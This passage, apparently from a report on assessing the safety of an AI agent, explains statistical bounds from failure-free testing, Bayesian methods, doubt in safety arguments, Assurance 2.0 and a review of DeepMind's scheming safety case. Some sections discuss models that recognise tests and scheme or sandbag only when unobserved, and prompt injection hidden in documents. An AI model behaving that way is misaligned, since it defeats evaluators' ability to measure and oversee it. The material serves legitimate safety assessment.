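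The critic is right about how companies should present such estimates. It is more honest to report "between about 0.0003 and 0.01 a year" than "0.0015", and the company should also say which guess widens the range most. In this example, it is the guess about how much the agent's help raises an attacker's chance of success.

A wide range can still be enough for a decision. The imaginary regulator's limit for hazard B was 1 in 200,000 a year, or 0.000005. Even the low end of the range is more than 60 times higher, so the company doesn't need a better estimate to know that the agent fails to meet the limit. To meet it, given the company's best guesses for the other figures, the safeguards would have to deny help in all but one in 3,000 attempts, and a few hundred successful tests could not show that they do.

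## What failure-free tests and operation can show

Suppose the company needs safeguards that let through no more than one in 3,000 attempts to get help with an attack. Its testers make 300 attempts, and the safeguards stop every one. Safeguards that let through one attempt in 200 would still produce this clean record about 22% of the time. A clean record rules out only failure rates high enough that the testers would almost certainly have seen a failure.

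### The rule of three

If a system fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, a statistician looks for the value of p that would give such a record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

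By the rule of three, the upper bound on the safeguards' failure rate is 1 in 100 after 300 attempts without a failure. The company would need about 9,000 such attempts to lower the bound to 1 in 3,000.

The 95% confidence in this bound means that if the true rate were above it, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what people knew about the safeguards beforehand, so it may not be 95%. The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it. Drug companies apply the rule to side effects that did not appear in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make such a side effect seem more common than it is.

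### Three million clean tasks

The limit for hazard A is 10 events in 10 million tasks, or one in a million. Suppose the agent completes 30,000 test tasks without destroying or leaking any data:

3 ÷ 30,000 = 1/10,000 events per task

10,000,000 tasks a year × 1/10,000 = 1,000 events a year

The test would therefore not rule out a rate 100 times the limit. The company would need 3 million failure-free tasks to bring the bound down to the limit.

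If the agent fails once, the company can still reach the limit with a longer test. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on automated vehicles, give a formula that allows for failures. For one failure, the company looks for the rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of seeing no more than one:

| Failures in the test | Tasks needed for a bound of one in a million |
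|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million |

The company has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 3 million tasks and extends the test to 4.7 million only after seeing a failure, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. This raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

A short test will also often reject a good agent. The engineers expect the agent with its confirmation step to cause two events a year, or one in 5 million tasks. At that rate, it would have about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3 million tasks, but a 75% chance of passing the longer test, which allows one failure.

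The company could collect the 3 million tasks from live use in less than four months. But so far it knows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Those tasks could therefore cause up to 300 events and cost customers up to $15 million, which is one reason to release a system in stages.

The alternative is to run the agent on copies of customers' systems, where mistakes hurt nobody. Many copies can run at once, so the test can be short. It may be harder to tell when the agent has failed. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A missing folder is easy to spot, but a leak may leave no trace. If the company's checks catch only half of the events, 3 million tasks without a recorded event give a bound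 of two in a million, which is double the limit.

### Where testing runs out

One in a million is a modest target by aviation standards. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such software would fail on average once every 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

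Testing can still take too long when engineers repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli made such a projection with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

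Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as faults are repaired. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later repairs tend to remove rarer faults, which take longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

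They also work out what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a failure-free period:

chance of no failure in the next t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the length of the clean record so far. When t equals t₀, the answer is one half, so there is an even chance that the clean record will last as long again. After 3 million clean tasks, the agent would have a 3/13 chance, or 23%, of getting through a full year of 10 million tasks without an event. The limit allows 10 events a year, so that may be good enough for hazard A, but it would be alarming if each event were a plane crash.

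These results have influenced standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty with automated vehicles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that their rates are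 no higher.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. But Waymo's cars drove most of those miles after entering service, so those miles could not have informed the original decision to release the cars.

This method cannot work for Hazard B. To show from the record alone that the agent meets a limit of 1 in 200,000 a year, the company would need 600,000 years without a catastrophe.

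### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

The rule of three uses only the test results, although engineers usually have other reasons to trust a system. Bayesian inference can include those reasons. Before the test, the engineers state their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then update it with the results.

A full probability distribution requires more detail than anyone can defend. An engineer might be able to justify a statement like "I am 90% sure that the agent causes no more than two events a year", but not the exact probability of every other rate. When tests produce few or no failures, the details the engineer invents to complete the distribution can determine the result.

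Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statement that the engineer can justify. Many priors are consistent with it, and the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that for a clean record this prior has just two possible failure rates. If the engineers are right, the system only just meets their goal. If they are wrong, it is only just worse than the limit, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n clean trials:

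confidence = θ(1 − g)^n ÷ [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here θ is the engineers' pre-test confidence that the system meets the goal g, and p is the limit they want to demonstrate.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the figures from Kalra and Paddock. Suppose engineers start out 90% confident that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. To be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million that the classical method requires. The death-free miles only have to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. Engineers who start out 10% confident that their car is 100 times safer need 476 million miles.

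For hazard A, the goal could be the engineers' prediction of two events a year:

| Confidence before testing that the agent meets the goal | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 million |
| 50% | 3.7 million |
| 90% | 930,000 |
| 95% | None |

The method can't protect a company from its own optimism, because engineers who are already 95% confident need no tests, as the last row shows. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the researchers behind the vehicle calculation, says that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

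So a reviewer should ask where the 90% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked in the same way, later proved free of safety faults. They also suggest giving the car a simple backup system that can stop it safely. If the backup doesn't rely on machine learning, engineers can check it by conventional methods. Bloomfield and colleagues include the conservative method in their safety case templates because good evidence of this kind could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

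The conservative method requires much more evidence after a failure. Suppose the engineers want to show a death rate below 4.12 per billion miles, and one death occurs. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would require 1.15 billion miles in all. The conservative method requires 3.9 billion, even if the engineers started with 90% confidence. This is because the least favourable assumption is now that a death would be almost impossible with a car that met the goal. The death is therefore strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

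### Tests that differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An AI company can easily break the first assumption by generating tests automatically. Suppose its 3 million tasks are 3,000 tasks, each repeated 1,000 times with different file names. If the agent handles every version of a task the same way, the company has only 3,000 independent trials. The bound is then 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 events a year.

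*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to trials that may not be independent. It also finds that confidence in a limit can come close to certainty even when the tests include failures. A few scattered failures are evidence that the tests varied, whereas a perfect record might mean either that the system is safe or that the tests kept repeating one easy situation.

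The mix of tasks in the tests also matters. Suppose the agent moves a database in only 300 of the 30,000 clean tests, but such moves make up 5% of customers' tasks. The bound for these moves is then 1 in 100. With 500,000 of them a year, the agent could cause up to 5,000 events, five times as many as the overall bound implies. The company can reduce this problem by matching the tests to the mix of tasks in its customers' records, and by applying the rule of three separately to the riskiest tasks and the most vulnerable customers. If small firms account for a tenth of 3 million clean tasks, the bound for them is 1 in 100,000, which is 10 times the limit.

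Even a good match can get worse after release. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes "practical drift", in which people gradually relax safeguards to improve performance and no accidents follow. For example, operators of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway might delay the point at which the automatic steering disengages, so that aircraft leave the runway faster. The lack of accidents then makes the change look harmless, although the risk has risen. The software company could make the same mistake if it had a quiet year and then dropped the confirmation step for "routine" deletions, because the quiet year would be evidence about an agent that had the step.

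### Attackers who look for the failures

Random tests measure how often the agent fails on typical requests, which attackers don't send. Suppose the agent leaks data in response to one wording in 10 million. A test with 3 million random wordings would have a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who found that wording could use it every time and publish it for others. The failure rate in use would then depend on how many people copied it. This affects hazard A as well as hazard B, because an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads for a customer.

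One trial is again a whole campaign, however many requests it includes. Suppose the company hires 20 expert teams, gives each a month, and none gets past the safeguards. The rule of three is slightly off with so few trials. The exact upper bound is 14%, so as many as one in seven equally capable teams might succeed. The company needs to show that at most one in 3,000 would succeed, which would take about 9,000 such campaigns.

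The result also applies only to attackers like the ones the company hired. A state with a larger budget could succeed where all 20 teams failed, and so could an amateur who reads about a new technique a year later. Tests by skilled attackers are still the best direct evidence about deliberate misuse, and the company learns more from how close the teams came than from the fact that none succeeded.

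### Models that change

A clean record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If the company updates the agent every month, each version completes about 830,000 tasks. Even with no events, the upper bound for each version would be about 36 events a year. No version would stay in use long enough for its own record to show that it met the limit.

Most updates change little, so discarding the earlier records seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far evidence about an old version can support a new one. Suppose the old version of a car has completed the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. It needs another 19 million clean miles if they are 99% sure, and another 170 million if they are 80% sure.

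The last figure is higher than the 69 million that a new car tested from scratch would need because the two calculations start from different assumptions. The 69 million figure assumes 90% confidence that the new car meets the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Engineers who can say only that the new car is probably no worse than the old one start with less confidence in its safety.

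*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes further methods for applying evidence from before an update to the updated software. Some of these methods assume that the update was an improvement. This assumption may be reasonable after a small repair to ordinary software, but retraining an AI model can change its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the purpose of the retraining. A claim of 99% confidence that the new model is no worse would therefore need strong support.

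The company also has to count failures fairly. If the agent leaks data, the engineers may retrain it and argue that the failure no longer counts. They can leave the failure out of the new version's record, but then they should also leave out the failure-free tasks that came before it.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a conventional program, an advanced AI model may be able to recognize a test from details such as an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient password, and it may then behave differently.

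This complicates the results of a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which training against scheming reduced its rate in tests from over 10% to under 1%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made the models less likely to scheme, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Suppose a model schemes in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. At first it recognises no tests, so it schemes in 10% of them. After training, it recognises 90% of them, and the measured rate falls to 1% even though its behaviour towards customers has not changed.

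The training may instead have worked, so that the model schemes less everywhere. Both effects could also be present, and the overall rate of scheming doesn't separate them. Evaluators can compare the rate when the model writes that it is being tested with the rate when it doesn't, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also build tests from records of real work, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

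A test may not count as a trial under the rule of three if the agent recognises that it is being tested. If the agent recognised 90% of its 3 million test tasks and behaved well in them only for that reason, the company would have 300,000 informative trials and a bound of 100 events a year. How much this matters depends on the cause of the harm. An agent that deletes a folder because it misread an instruction would probably make the same mistake in a test it recognised. If it deletes the folder to hide evidence, it probably would not do so when it knew it was being tested.

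Evaluators also design scheming tests to tempt the model, whereas ordinary tasks seldom tempt it. If one in 10,000 of the agent's 10 million yearly tasks offered a similar temptation, the agent would face 1,000 temptations a year. If it schemed in 1% of them, it would make 10 attempts. If one task in 100 offered such a temptation, the same rate would produce 1,000 attempts. Reducing the scheming rate in tests tenfold would reduce the yearly number of attempts tenfold only if the temptations in real use resemble those in the tests.

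Barrett and colleagues allowed for this gap between tests and use in their 2026 review of DeepMind's stealth tests. If developers also track how often models recognise tests, as OpenAI now recommends, a reviewer can at least judge how much to discount a failure-free record.

### Evidence that can move the bound

The company can get more from testing if it tests its safeguards separately. Suppose that in 30,000 tasks the agent tries to delete or send data without authority 30 times, and the confirmation step stops all 30. The agent makes such an attempt in about 1 task in 1,000. Thirty clean trials of the confirmation step give a bound of about 1 in 10 on the share of attempts that it misses:

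1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

This is the same bound that the company got from 30,000 clean tasks, so dividing the record into steps adds nothing by itself. But the company can also invent 3,000 unauthorised actions and present them to the confirmation step directly. If the step stops all of them:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

About 33,000 trials then support nearly the same claim as 3 million would. To allow for chance in the first figure, the company would need about 4,000 invented actions. The saving depends on whether the invented actions are as hard to catch as the ones the agent really attempts. The step also relies on customers, who may refuse an obviously strange request in a test but approve a plausible one when they are busy.

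Denney and Pai propose continuing this kind of measurement after release. They set a target for each safeguard as well as for the accident, and count how often each safeguard fails over a stated number of operations. Failures of a single safeguard are more common than accidents, so they can reveal drift even when no accident has occurred. For the agent, the company could record how often customers approve a request and then try to undo the result.

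Changing the design can help more than any number of tests. Suppose a small conventional program makes a backup before every deletion, and the agent has no permission to bypass it. Engineers can inspect that program completely, which they can't do with the model. Most deletions would be recoverable whatever the agent's error rate, although the backup wouldn't help with leaks. The engineers could also defend a higher starting confidence in the Bayesian calculation.

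Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a description of a system, not to the actual system. For example, engineers might prove that a backup program copies every file in the folders it knows about, but the proof would not cover files on an unlisted drive that a customer connects later.

They are equally cautious about a developer's track record. If a development method has produced 10 successful products out of 10, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is:

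(10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 92%

That leaves a one-in-12 chance of failure, even if the new product is just like the others. An AI model trained with more computing power and new methods may differ from earlier ones, so the company's record with those models would justify less than 92% confidence that the new one won't fail.

For hazard B, the most useful evidence would be about what the agent can do. If experts with full access, no safeguards and plenty of time can't get the agent to complete an essential step of an attack, less skilled attackers probably can't either. A few dozen thorough attempts could be stronger evidence than thousands of trials of the safeguards without a failure. But the company would have to show that the agent was not hiding the ability, and that nobody could later add it with better tools or further training.

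## Doubts about the argument and how to treat them

The company's best guess for hazard B, 0.0015 catastrophes a year, assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If the agent is hiding an ability, or the specialists overlooked a route to harm, the guess is wrong even if the arithmetic is right. The range around the guess doesn't allow for this, because the company calculated it from the same argument.

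Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk on condition that the argument for it is sound. To find the total risk, a reader also has to count the chance that the argument is flawed:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

Suppose reviewers think the company's argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the risk would be 0.05 a year. Their estimate is higher than the company's 0.015 for the agent without safeguards, because an argument that is wrong about the safeguards may also be wrong about the agent's abilities.

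(0.0015 × 90%) + (0.05 × 10%) = 0.00135 + 0.005 ≈ 0.0064 a year

The total is about four times the company's figure, and most of it comes from the chance of error. The company could try to lower it in several ways:

| Change | Total risk a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0064 |
| Halve the argued risk, to 0.00075 | 0.0057 |
| Argue that the risk is zero | 0.0050 |
| Halve the chance of error, to 5% | 0.0039 |

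Halving the argued risk with a better monitor would lower the total by only about a tenth, while halving the doubt would lower it by more than a third. A safeguard that still worked when the argument was wrong, such as a strict limit on the agent's permissions, could lower the total as much as halving the doubt. If it cut the risk in that case from 0.05 to 0.025, the total would also be about 0.0039.

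The doubt also restricts what the company can claim. For the company to meet the imaginary regulator's limit of 1 in 200,000 a year, the chance that its argument is wrong would have to be below 1 in 10,000, even if the argued risk were zero.

The correction matters much less for hazard A. If the company argues for two events a year, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 10, the expected number is 2.8 a year, which is still well below the limit. Ord and colleagues recommend the extra analysis for risks with a very low estimated probability and very high stakes.

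### How often arguments turn out to be wrong

Nobody has measured how often safety cases contain serious errors, so Ord and colleagues look at error rates in other careful work. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of the drugs they give. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These rates make it hard to believe that the company's argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, though they don't prove that the chance is 10%.

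Reviewers can estimate the chance more carefully by dividing the argument into a theory, a model and a calculation:

chance that the argument is sound = chance that the theory is adequate × chance that the model is adequate, given the theory × chance that the calculation is correct

An argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model is incomplete, or its calculations contain a mistake. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using a theory that was inadequate because physicists did not yet know that radioactivity heats the planet. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because, although they understood the physics, their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units where another expected metric.

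For hazard B, the theory might be that a catastrophe requires one of the routes the specialists listed. The model would include the steps and probabilities they chose. If the reviewers are 95% sure of the theory, 96% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculation, the argument has about a 90% chance of being sound. Rechecking the arithmetic takes little effort, but it would raise this to at most about 91%.

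Small doubts add up in a long argument. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument that the RHIC collider would not create a killer strangelet. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. That is far larger than the argument's upper bound on the risk, which is two in a billion a year.

Five years after the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began running, Tegmark and Bostrom found that its safety argument gave too much weight to the Earth's survival. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The error turned out not to matter, but the physicists who approved the collider could not have known that.

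One objection is that uncertainty could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. This is true of a mid-range estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that the reasoning of Ord and colleagues could itself be wrong. They reply with the example of a reported risk of one in a billion, which their method would raise to one in a million. Someone who gives their method only a 10% chance of being right should still put the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

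The risk if the argument is unsound is the least well supported number in the formula. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it should be for a collider. If the reviewers of hazard B chose 0.005 instead of 0.05, the total would be about 0.0019, not far above the company's claim. A company that wants to use the lower figure should justify it, for instance by showing which safeguards would still work if its account of the agent's abilities were wrong.

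### Adding a second argument

No argument can remove all doubt about itself, but a second one can cover some of the cases in which the first fails. Giddings and Mangano took this approach when critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might create a black hole. They argued first that any such black hole would evaporate. If it did not, they argued, it would also be unable to lose its electric charge, so it would be no more dangerous than the black holes that cosmic rays would already have made. If that was wrong too, the black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or belong to a type that would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before the LHC could be dangerous in this way.

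Ord and colleagues consider the combined argument much stronger than any one part, but still not strong enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the whole argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They found no substantive argument for a figure that low.

The software company could support its estimate for hazard B with a separate argument that the agent lacks an ability every attacker would need. Suppose either argument would be enough alone and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, and the total risk falls to about 0.002 a year. But both may rely on the same tests. If the second argument is wrong in half the cases where the first is, the chance that both are wrong is 5%, and the total risk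 is 0.0039 a year. Two arguments from the same team, using the same data, may therefore provide less support than two independent arguments would.

### Assuming the worst about an error

Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues avoid the hardest estimate by assuming that failure is certain whenever the claim is false. If y is the claimed probability of failure and x is the doubt about the claim, then:

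probability of failure ≤ y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

For hazard B, with a 10% doubt and a claim of 0.0015, the bound is about 0.101 a year. This bound treats a catastrophe as certain if the argument is wrong, so it is not a realistic estimate. It is more useful for deciding how much confidence a claim needs. A company could show that a probability is no higher than 1 in 1,000, without assuming anything about the error, by claiming 1 in 10,000 with about 99.91% confidence. With less than 99.9% confidence, even a claim of zero would not be enough.

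Few safety cases could justify so much confidence. Operating experience can sometimes support a less pessimistic assumption, as in conservative Bayesian inference, because a system that was certain to fail would soon fail. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the company has to reduce the doubt directly.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher in London, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American institute SRI, have developed a method for doing this called Assurance 2.0. Their paper *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) sets out the method's layers.

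The team first checks the argument's structure. Each step connects a claim to the subclaims that support it, and a side claim states any conditions the step depends on. If the subclaims and the side claim are all true, the claim above them must be true. For example, the company might claim that its safeguards deny help in 90% of attempts because refusals stop 70% and the monitor stops two thirds of the rest. A side claim would be that testers measured the monitor on attempts that had already got past the refusals. If they tested it on ordinary requests instead, the step fails even if the results were good.

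The team then weighs the evidence by separating what a test measured from what the team wants to conclude. If a monitor stopped 200 of 300 attempts by hired testers, the conclusion that it will stop two thirds of real attackers needs its own justification. The team also asks how much more likely the result would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. In an invented example from Bloomfield and Rushby, correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but faulty software also passes 33% of the time because the method for judging its answers is unreliable. A pass is then only about three times as likely with correct software as with faulty software. If the testers first check that the specification is testable, faulty software passes 13% of the time, and a pass becomes more than seven times as likely with correct software.

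The team next looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. A defeater for hazard B might be that the agent recognised the tests. The team can answer it with evidence, change the design so that it no longer matters, or withdraw the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. This standard is demanding but doesn't require certainty.

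Some defeaters will remain because removing them is impossible or not worth the cost. The team records each one as a residual doubt (Bloomfield and Rushby now prefer "residual concern") and estimates how much harm could follow if it were wrong to leave the doubt in place. They use four sizes:

- A significant doubt carries a risk above the threshold for concern on its own. The team can't leave it in the case and must eliminate or mitigate it.
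- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could together exceed it.
- A group of minor doubts is manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- A negligible doubt would stay below the threshold even if there were many others like it.

Only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain at the final assessment.

### Residual doubt and residual risk

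A residual doubt is a known weakness in the argument, while residual risk is the harm that may still happen after safeguards are in place. Even with its confirmation step, the software agent is expected to destroy or leak data twice a year. Those two events are residual risk, and customers would suffer them even if everyone were certain of the estimate. Customers might also approve requests without reading them, which is a residual doubt because it could make the estimate wrong.

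The company may be able to remove the doubt without making anyone safer. If a study found that customers do read the requests, it would show that the risk had been two events a year all along. A new safeguard can lower the risk but add doubts about whether it works.

A doubt still has to count towards the decision, because it may turn out to be justified. Suppose the company sets its threshold for concern at one extra event a year, a tenth of the limit for hazard A:

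| Doubt | Chance that it is justified | Extra events a year at worst | Chance × extra events | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers approve requests without reading them | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | Significant |
| Some leaks leave no trace in the records | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | Minor |
| The tests included too few database moves | 5% | 4 | 0.2 | Minor |
| Some log entries show the wrong time | 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 | Negligible |

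The company must deal with the first doubt before release, perhaps by watching how customers respond or by making every deletion reversible. The two minor doubts add up to 0.5, so the company can manage them as a group. If reviewers found three more minor doubts of 0.2 each, the total would be 1.1 and the group would no longer be acceptable. Each minor doubt looks harmless alone, so the company needs a complete list to notice when the total is too high.

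For hazard B, the same method can only give rough estimates. When the worst result is a catastrophe, even a 1% chance that a doubt is justified may matter.

### The review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outside reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first read the case separately to avoid groupthink, then checked its logic, modelled the system, drew up their own list of routes to harm and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias towards confirming that it was safe.

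DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The reviewers found counter-examples to the first branch, which assumes that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed, even though no stealth was involved.

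Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. But the CrowdStrike failure is enough to refute a claim that such harm can't happen. DeepMind could narrow its claim to deliberate sabotage, though it would then need another argument to cover accidents. DeepMind described its evidence for the claim about human oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees.

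The second branch depends on tests of the model's behaviour. The reviewers thought that the tests of situational awareness and stealth only weakly supported a claim about real deployment. DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which the model deliberately does badly on the tests. The stealth tests also overlapped, so they provided less independent evidence than the same number of separate tests would have.

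The counter-cases include broader doubts about the argument. AI systems work faster than employees, many copies may make the same mistake, and the people who check the systems' work may get tired or trust it too much. Tests of the finished model also provide little evidence about whether the company's own processes would catch a problem.

DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters but still expected its case to hold in the near future. It didn't say how large the risk from each one was or why that risk was acceptable. Under the reviewers' rule, nobody can accept the residual risk while a case has unmitigated defeaters. The rule does allow residual doubts if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted their risks. But if nobody has estimated the risk from a defeater, no one can tell whether the remaining risk is within the limit. For the same reason, the reviewers did not estimate confidence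 in the whole case.

DeepMind had little contact with the reviewers and may have had answers or documents it didn't publish. The reviewers praise the case for its unusually clear structure and say its gaps reflect the state of the field. Many of their concerns came up when each of them first read the case alone. With closer contact, they could have sent it back early and asked for the missing analysis. This suggests that a developer should arrange a short review before a long one.

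### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A sound argument doesn't help much if the person who relies on it can't follow it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, warns that release decisions now happen under time pressure and that AI can write coherent documents without any person understanding the risks. A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but it is weaker evidence of understanding if a model wrote it.

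One of two proposed additions is an "Understanding Basis", which shows that the argument is coherent, rests on facts and fits with what outsiders know. It also lists the argument's simplifications, with the reason each is true enough for the decision. For hazard B, one simplification is that the agent doesn't attract new attackers. That may be true enough for a trial with 20 known customers, but not for a public release.

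In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand the case well enough to decide and gives evidence. The evidence should show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise it. For example, an examiner might ask the company's chief executive what would happen to hazard A if the agent's workload doubled. The decision-maker also records what they do not understand and whether it matters.

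The researchers tried the method on the fictional company RobotCorp and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were able to write the documents and devise the tests, and they changed the system and the safety argument as a result. But no one has taken the tests yet, so it is unclear whether the tests would expose an executive who had only learned the right answers.

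### Putting numbers on confidence

The 10% doubt about hazard B's argument was invented, and a real company would need a source for its figure. Stephen Barrett and colleagues explored one source, a Delphi panel, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). Members of such a panel give separate estimates, see each other's answers and reasons without names, and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues used language models as the members, which makes the exercise easy to repeat. But the models may share the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be weak evidence.

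Barrett and colleagues also considered how a developer would keep a safety case for cyber misuse up to date. They were 48% confident that the developer would detect new attacks, 81% confident that it would revise the case within five days of detection, and 56% confident that it would take the system offline within a day of the main claim becoming false. Multiplying these figures gives about 22%. Adding the three doubts instead gives 115%, which leaves no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think multiplication is right here because each step depends on the one before. By either calculation, the developer should not rely on the claim.

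The choice of formula can matter far more than the estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby take three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% and combine them in different ways:

| How the subclaims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must be true, with no assumption about how the doubts overlap | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the claim | 85% |
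| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

A developer could reach 99.7% simply by treating three necessary conditions as three independent proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the first two formulas for general use, but stopped because the results fall with each level of the argument and hardly reflect its content. They now choose a formula based on how the subclaims support the claim.

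In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 ways of calculating confidence and found examples where each gave implausible results. They report little evidence that any proposed technique would give practitioners trustworthy results. Supporters of a technique usually offer one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study.

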